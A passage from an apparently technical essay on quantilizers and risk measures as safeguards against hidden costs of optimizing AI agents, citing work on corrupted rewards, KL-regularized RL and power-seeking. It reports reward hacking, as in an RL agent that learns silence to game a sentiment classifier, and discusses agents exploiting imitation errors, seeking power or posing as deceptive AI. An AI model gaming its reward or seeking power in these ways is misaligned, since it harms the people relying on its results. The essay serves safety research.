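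Even so, its gain is only 0.38 standard deviations a step, compared with 2.67 for a single choice at the same q. The total gain grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the gain per step falls to 0.17 over 250 steps. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which this arithmetic partly explains.

Selecting whole sequences is also hard in practice. A language model can write 100 complete essays and discard 99, but a trader can't carry out 100 different years of trades and keep the best. An agent in the trader's position has to simulate the sequences with a model of the world, and errors in that model become another source of false scores.

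An agent that acts step by step can still respect a total cap by keeping a running product of its density ratios. If the cap is 100 and its first two actions have ratios of 5 and 2, a factor of 10 remains. A third action that the agent takes half as often as people do has a ratio of 1/2, so the remaining factor doubles to 20. If the remaining factor falls to 1, the agent can stay within the cap by imitating people from then on, which makes every later ratio 1.

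### CVaR of the total and CVaR at each step

CVaR's limit on the density ratio can be divided among steps in the same way. A base policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Together with the world's responses, it determines the probability of every trajectory, or possible course of events. An agent with a different policy changes only the action probabilities, so a trajectory's density ratio is the product of the action ratios along it. If that product never exceeds 1/q, the agent's expected total hidden cost is at most the CVaR of that cost under the base policy. The agent may be unable to reach this bound because it can't change how the world responds.

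If the agent has a separate cap of 1/q at each step, the matching measure also applies CVaR at each step. It takes the CVaR of the last step's cost, adds it to the cost of the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and repeats this back to the first step. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), on planning routes for planetary exploration, calls this a dynamic risk measure and the CVaR of the total cost a static one.

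Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance each day of choosing an action that costs 100. Over ten days, their expected cost is 100. The static CVaR at level 0.1, the average over the worst tenth of ten-day periods, is about 285. The dynamic version is 1,000, because an agent whose density ratio is capped at 10 each day can choose the costly action every day.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connect the static version to errors in a model of the world. They imagine an adversary that multiplies the probability of each state transition by some factor. The product of these factors along any trajectory must not exceed a budget η. They prove that the highest expected total cost the adversary can cause is the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η.

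Suppose the daily loss of 100 now happens by chance, with η = 10. The adversary could use the full factor of 10 to make the first day's loss certain, for an expected total of 100 + 90 = 190. It can raise the total to 285 by instead making whole periods with several losses more likely, but then its changes must depend on how many losses have already happened. Chow and colleagues let the changes depend only on the current state, so their equality generally needs a state that records the losses so far.

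They describe the per-step version as very conservative because the worst can happen at every step. That is a fair objection when the concern is model error, since a model is unlikely to be wrong in the worst direction every day. But a quantilizer that selects afresh each day can choose the costly action every day, so the figure of 1,000 isn't pessimistic for it.

### Plans that don't last

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning the best plan at the start may no longer be best later by the same measure. Suppose a trade has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and otherwise loses nothing. If it goes wrong, the firm can close its position for a certain loss of 60, or hold on and lose either 100 or nothing with equal probability.

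At the start, the worst tenth of cases are those in which the trade goes wrong. The CVaR at level 0.1 is the average loss in those cases, which is 60 if the firm plans to close and 50 if it plans to hold, so the firm plans to hold. Then the trade goes wrong, and the firm recalculates at level 0.1. The worst tenth of outcomes from holding now all lose 100, so the firm abandons its plan and prefers to close at a loss of 60.

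The remedy is to change the level as events unfold. In the rule that Chow and colleagues use, the new level is the old one times the worst-case density ratio of what happened. The bad trade was ten times as likely in the worst case, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1. At level 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the firm holds on as planned. This is equivalent to tracking the running product of ratios. A level of 0.01 leaves a factor of 100, and after an event with a ratio of 5, the level is 0.05 and the remaining factor is 20.

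Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this rule and claimed that it finds the policy with the best CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showing that the algorithm can miss that policy. The failure can occur with just a random starting state and one decision, and dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't fix it.

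The algorithm gets the order of moves wrong. A firm has to settle its policy before the adversary decides which states to make more likely, but the algorithm picks the best action separately for each possible division of the risk among states, as if the firm could see the adversary's choice first. It can therefore overstate how well the firm will do. The rule does give the right CVaR for a fixed policy, because the firm then has no actions left to adapt.

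Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, went further and constructed a problem in which no single policy whose actions depend on the state and the current risk level is best for every starting level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the total so far, instead of a risk level, don't have this flaw. People can't track a hidden cost this way because they don't observe it. But a quantilizer that plans how to use a total cap has no adversary in its calculation. It chooses the density ratios itself to maximize a known score, so the algorithm can't put two players' moves in the wrong order.

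### Limiting visits to states

The compounding disappears if hidden costs are attached to the states an agent visits. A state describes the current situation, such as the firm's holdings and the time of day. Each visit to a state s has a hidden cost c(s), which is zero or positive, and the weight given to a visit shrinks by a constant factor with each step. As in the one-shot game, an adversary chooses the costs, and their average under the base policy can't exceed k.

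Let d_P(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and d_Q(s) the agent's share, with later time counting for less in both. If R is the largest ratio of d_Q(s) to d_P(s), the worst hidden cost is again k × R, and the agent's guaranteed value is

Σ d_Q(s) × U(s) − k × R

Shares of time have taken the place of action probabilities, and the number of steps no longer appears.

The best agent usually doesn't spend all its time in a top slice of states, because it can't move between states at will. Suppose a trade takes three days, one to buy, one to hold and one to sell, and the score counts only selling days. A top slice would contain only selling days, but no agent can sell every day. If people sell on 5 per cent of days, they also buy on 5 per cent and hold on 5 per cent. A cap of 5 lets the agent do each five times as often, on 25 per cent of days, and stay idle for the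 rest. Raising the cap above about 6.7 makes no difference, because no agent can sell on more than a third of days.

The agent doesn't need to remember its history. Any policy that does can be replaced with one that uses the old policy's average action probabilities for each state at each time. The new policy is as likely as the old one to be in any given state at any given time, so its score and worst hidden cost are the same. Because each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor, the agent can also average over time and use the same probabilities whenever it is in a given state. It may still have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary maximizer never needs to.

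A computer can find the best policy by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The program maximizes

Σ x(s, a) × U(s) − k × R

subject to two conditions. The total time in each state must be at most R × d_P(s), and it must also match the rate at which the agent starts in or arrives at that state. The objective and the conditions are all linear in x and R, so the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. In state s, the agent then takes each action with probability proportional to x(s, a).

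All this assumes that harm is a fixed property of a state. In the example with ten sales, suppose the state records the hour and how many sales in a row the agent has made. People reach ten in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so an agent with a cap of 10 reaches it with probability at most 10⁻⁹. The cap allows the agent to sell for certain in the first hour, but it limits the probability of two sales in a row to 0.1, so an agent that does this can sell no more often than people do in the second hour.

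If the state records only the hour and the latest order, the guarantee fails. People sell in a given hour 10 per cent of the time, so an agent with a cap of 10 can sell every hour and crash the market each day without exceeding the cap for any state. Designers can always add more history to the state, but this takes more computing time. A record of the last ten orders, with ten possible kinds of order, needs ten billion states. If the state contains the entire history, the cap on visits is the same as a cap on whole trajectories.

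### When the reward signal is false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also attaches errors to states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, and the two differ in a few states. The agent sees only the observed reward. In the simplest version, it wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Because the agent picks only once, the cap applies only once, however long the agent runs.

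If m states have false rewards and N states pass the threshold δ, the long-run average true reward is at least δ × (1 − m/N). Here the base distribution is uniform over all states, e is the share with false rewards, and q is the share that passes the threshold, so m/N equals e/q, the earlier limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The paper also assumes that high rewards are common enough that at least a share 1 − δ of states have a reward of δ or more. Under that assumption, the best threshold is 1 − √e, which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √e)², or about 0.94 if one state in 1,000 has a false reward.

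Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can end up with almost no true reward. The same can happen to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, because it may have no way to tell which states give a false reward.

Sampling from high-scoring policies instead of states wouldn't give this protection. Many different policies may get their reward from the same false state, so choosing among them at random still leads there. The 1/q bound still holds but is of little use, because a random policy already visits the false state often, so the cost budget is large. Everitt and colleagues therefore choose policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states. Their guarantee is weak when the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and they offer this general version for theoretical purposes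 only.

The guarantees apply to the long run and don't cover harm during exploration. In the simple version, the agent visits every state, including any dangerous ones, and the proof assumes that it can always get out again. A trading agent couldn't rely on that assumption when exploring a market crash, because it might not recover from its losses.

In the experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Softmax Q-learning is a variant that tries higher-valued actions more often. The last row is the average implied by the definition of the quantilizing agent.

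| Agent | One goal tile | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Implied by the definition | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should select the same tiles and give the same results. With two or four goal tiles, the results are roughly the same. With one goal tile, the agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 spent most of their time on the false tile, although a random pick between two tiles should have put them there only half the time. The threshold can't explain this, so the cause is probably how the agents were programmed or how they explored.

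The quantilizing agents' results vary between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that picks one tile and stays there earns either about 0.9 or nothing. Picking a new tile from time to time would give the same average with less variation. But if a single visit to the false tile could do lasting damage, switching tiles would be a mistake, because the agent would almost certainly reach the false tile sooner or later.

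## What if the base distribution is wrong, unsafe or poorly measured?

Capping visits to states, like capping single actions or whole sequences, limits hidden cost to a multiple of its value under the base distribution P. If P models human behavior poorly, or if people sometimes do terrible things, a disaster can still happen within that limit. CVaR has the same weakness because it only reweights cases that P already contains.

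### What P leaves out

Suppose a firm takes P from records of 1,000 trading days, none of which includes a crash. At every level, the CVaR of its losses is then at most the loss on the worst recorded day. Missing events protect a quantilizer that draws its trades from the same records, because it can't make a trade that nobody made. But if the firm calculates the CVaR from the records while the agent samples from a model trained on them, the model may propose trades that no trader has ever made, and the CVaR doesn't account for those.

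The protection also excludes good ideas that nobody has had and makes very rare ones nearly unreachable. If one trader in a billion would think of a brilliant strategy, a 0.01-quantilizer uses it with probability at most one in ten million. To use it half the time, an agent would need a cap of 500 million, and the same cap would apply to every equally rare harmful plan.

### Errors in a learned copy of people

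Engineers usually can't sample from people, so they train a model to imitate them. Let B be the model's distribution, and keep P for the people's. If B never makes an action more than r times as likely as people do, then

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q ≤ r × P(a)/q

The cap relative to people is r/q, and the expected hidden cost is at most r × k/q. With r = 2 and q = 0.01, the cap is 200. Raising q to 0.02 brings the cap back to 100 but lowers the gain from 2.67 to 2.42 standard deviations if scores are normal. Only overestimates loosen the cap. If B makes a good action half as likely as people do, the agent may perform worse, but the limit on cost does not rise.

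Small errors in the probability of each word multiply over a reply. If a language model is 1 per cent more likely than a person to choose each word of a 500-word reply, it is about 145 times as likely as a person to write the whole reply.

If the model sometimes takes an action that people never take, r is infinite. We can then use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. If B is at distance d from P, it assigns probability at most d to behaviour that people never show, and the quantilizer assigns that behaviour at most d/q. With d = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, so a model that differs from people in one draw in a thousand can produce an agent that does something people never do one time in ten. At d = 0.01, every action the agent takes could be one that people never take.

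A mistake reaches the slice only if it scores well. This is plausible when the score is also a learned model, because that model has probably seen no such behaviour either. The cost budget k gives no protection against such mistakes, because it was measured on human actions. If no action can cost more than M, the expected cost is at most (k + d × M)/q. In the running example, with a mean cost of 0.79 and a maximum of 500, an error of d = 0.001 raises this limit from 79 to 129.

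Ordinary training is unlikely to make the error small enough. It raises the probability that a language model gives to human text, which amounts to reducing KL(P, B), the divergence of people from the model. If people never show some behaviour, B's probability for it is at most KL(P, B), so the quantilizer's is at most KL(P, B)/q. Keeping this bound below 1 per cent at q = 0.01 requires a KL below 0.0001 for a whole decision. Over a reply of 500 words, that is 0.0000002 per word, and a language model is very unlikely to match people that closely.

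A KL penalty on the agent doesn't close the gap. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people never take a certain action, but the model and the agent both take it with the same tiny probability. The agent's KL from the model is zero and the people's KL from the model is tiny, but the agent's KL from the people is infinite. Limits on density ratios do combine, as the cap of r/q shows, but someone still has to establish r, and training doesn't measure it.

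### The same problem for a risk analyst

An analyst who fits a distribution to past losses has to allow for errors in the fit. Deo calculates how the worst-case CVaR grows as q shrinks when the true distribution may lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the fitted one. Suppose the fitted chance of a loss above t is 1/t³. The CVaR is then 15 at q = 0.001 and 150 at q = 0.000001, so a thousandfold cut in q multiplies it by ten. The next table shows roughly what the same cut does to the worst case. The row for the ratio limit follows from the cap, not from Deo, since a ratio of at most r turns CVaR at level q into CVaR at level q/r at worst.

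| Allowed error in the fitted distribution | Growth in worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 10 times |
| Chi-squared within a limit | 100 times |
| Wasserstein distance within a limit | 1,000 times |
| KL within a limit | Already infinite |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. An average shift of δ can add up to δ/q to the CVaR, because in the worst case only the top q-fraction moves. This has the same form as the 1/q bound on hidden cost. The infinite entry holds for every KL limit above zero, since some distribution within the limit has an infinite mean.

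Lighter tails reduce the inflation under a chi-squared limit but increase it under a Wasserstein limit. If the fitted losses are normal, the chi-squared worst case is only about 1.4 times the fitted CVaR at small q. The Wasserstein worst case still adds δ/q to the fitted CVaR, which grows very slowly as q falls.

### Simple plans in new situations

Cohen and colleagues also explain why a learned model might overestimate dangerous behaviour in particular. They study an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human data. The imitator halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length, then updates on the data by Bayes' rule.

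Suppose something happens that has never happened before and is easy to describe. One program predicts that people will carry on as usual, and another predicts that from then on they will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both predict usual behaviour before the event, so they fit the data equally well. The second program is longer by Δ bits, because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. The imitator must therefore give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ after the event, even if no human would ever act that way.

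A KL-limited agent can wait for such an event and then use its KL allowance to switch to the reward-seeking plan. Cohen and colleagues prove that the allowance it needs doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen, except that more data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented. That helps very little, because the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

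The theorem concerns KL, but the proof applies to the cap as well. The imitator follows the whole plan with probability at least 2^−Δ, so the plan's density ratio never exceeds 2^Δ. An agent with that cap on its whole future could therefore follow the plan with certainty. If Δ is 30, the cap is about a billion, far looser than a mild quantilizer's. But the imitator's probability of following the plan could be higher than 2^−Δ, because other programs may lead to similar behaviour and nobody has an upper limit on their combined probability.

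The accompanying experiment used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and then a reinforcement learning agent took over the teacher's side. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 over the conversation.

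With a KL budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once both sides are silent the base model predicts more silence. With a budget of 10, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 89 per cent of comparisons at a budget of 20 and 85 per cent at 10.

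These budgets are loose compared with a quantilizer's limit. An agent that always follows some pattern has a KL equal to the log of one over the pattern's base probability. A budget of 10 therefore lets an agent always follow any pattern that the base model produces at least once in 22,000 conversations, and a budget of 20 any that it produces at least once in 485 million. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole conversations could raise these two rates to at most one in 220 and one in 4.9 million.

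Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers fall silent in this way less than once in 22,000 conversations, and that the agent was therefore exploiting an error in Mixtral, but they didn't measure the rate. They also acknowledge that one step of the theory went untested, because silence was easy to describe for reasons other than being the best way to earn reward.

Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of people gives it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people do, so r is 1. Suppose two plausible models give three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the imitator asks for help one time in five. A quantilizer would need help less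 often because it can scale up these lowest values. At q = 0.5 it may take the first action with probability up to 1 and the second with probability up to 0.6. These limits add up to more than 1, so it can act every time without asking for help.

Nobody has built this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

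### Random actions as the base

Engineers could avoid copying errors by choosing a P they can write down exactly, such as a uniform distribution over plans. But a quantilizer with this P is almost the same as a maximizer that must fit its plan into log2(1/q) bits. Random bits produce any particular n-bit plan with probability 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n does at least as well as the best n-bit plan. Conversely, a maximizer could search a fixed list of a few times 1/q random plans and output only the number of the best one, which takes little more than log2(1/q) bits. A critic could conclude that a quantilizer is no safer than an AI with a very narrow output channel.

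That is right for random plans, but the same number of bits achieves much more with a better P. Suppose P is random typing on a keyboard with 30 keys, and a useful trade takes 20 keystrokes. A particular trade then comes up about three times in 10³⁰ attempts, and q has to be about that small for the agent to do anything useful, which makes the cap so loose that it excludes almost nothing. If P is instead the distribution of orders that human traders place, every draw is already a sensible order, and a 0.01-quantilizer can use its 6.6 bits to pick a good one.

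A uniform base also favours outcomes that keep an agent's options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three different scores can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them. With P uniform over the outcomes and q = 2/3, a quantilizer picks evenly between the two highest-scoring ones, so it always survives in two of the six cases and survives half the time in the other four.

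Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for quantilizers with a uniform base, and for best-of-n, satisficers and several other kinds of agent. Roughly, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many goals lead the agent to favour the larger set as the smaller. They see this as a sign that capable agents will tend to seek power, since an agent that stays alive and holds resources can usually reach more outcomes.

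For quantilizers, the result seems to me to depend more on the base distribution than on selection. At q = 1 the agent ignores its score and still survives two times in three, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A base distribution of human decisions doesn't have this symmetry between outcomes. If people seize control of an institution once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, whatever its goal. Turner (2022) notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, that the results don't apply to agents whose decisions can't be redirected by changing a parameter such as the goal. A mild quantilizer with a human base comes close to being such an agent for any outcome that people rarely bring about.

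### Language models as the base

A language model is the obvious stand-in for people today. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, by Adam Jermyn, proposes prompting one with the start of a text in which a good person explains how they plan to do a task. The model might instead continue the text as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable good person should give better plans, but it also makes harmful plans more likely, because capable people can do more damage.

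Prompting a model to act as a capable person is itself a form of selection. If one person in 1,000 fits the description and the prompt works as intended, the model makes such a person's plans 1,000 times as likely as they are among people in general. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses this model as its base can multiply a plan's probability by up to another 100, so the cap relative to people in general is 100,000. A firm that measured its cost budget on ordinary traders would have to measure it again for the new prompt.

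Jermyn worries more about rare samples. As q falls, the agent might return the work of a better biologist than any now alive, or a real biologist's best work. It might also return the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, since the model's training data includes plenty of text about such systems. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing makes a language model more powerful only to the extent that it also makes the model more dangerous.

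One commenter replies that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than other kinds of agent, not necessarily safer than the model it samples from. They consider the statistical trade-off less important than the possibility that the training data are unsafe. This is the stronger point, because the e/q limit on the probability of a catastrophe gives little protection if e, the probability under the base distribution, is already high.

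Another commenter suggests training the model on its own best outputs, so that an ordinary sample gradually becomes as good as a rare one used to be. Jermyn doubts that this would be safe, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. The cap also gives a more specific reason for doubt, because if the model learns perfectly from its own top tenth in each round, five rounds multiply the density ratio by up to 100,000, the same as a single selection with q = 0.00001.

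The guarantee needs only a limit on the average hidden cost under P, although that average is hard to measure when a few actions are enormously costly. A third comment wrongly claims, and Jermyn agrees, that the guarantee fails unless the hidden cost of every action has an upper limit.

### Counting catastrophes

Suppose people draw N samples from the base distribution, check each one and find no catastrophe. If the true rate were 3/N, they would have had about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, so they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/N.

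Keeping a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of catastrophe at one in a million per decision requires a base rate e of at most one in 100 million. Certifying that rate takes about 300 million samples with no catastrophe, or about 470 million with one. A firm with 1,000 traders who each make 100 trades a day would need 12 years to record 300 million trades, and the market would change in the meantime.

A small audit, such as the few hundred trades described earlier, can give a reasonable estimate of common hidden costs but almost no protection against rare disasters. If 300 trades include no catastrophe, we can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer can multiply that rate by up to 100, so the audit guarantees nothing.

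Testing the quantilizer directly means checking about three million of its outputs. If each output takes 100 draws from the model, that is again 300 million draws, but people have a hundredth as many results to check. This test covers only the proxy utility that the agent used, whereas a test of the base distribution covers every proxy, including ones written later.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that reduces the number of samples needed by creating unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and sampling from those. To correct for this, the method weights each harmful output by a density ratio, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate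 of about one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful output about 95 per cent of the time.

If the same saving held for much rarer events, 300 million samples would become 15 to 30 million. It might not hold, because an unsafe version of a model produces the kinds of harm its designers had in mind, and other kinds could be just as rare in it. People would also miss hidden costs they hadn't thought to look for, however many samples they drew.
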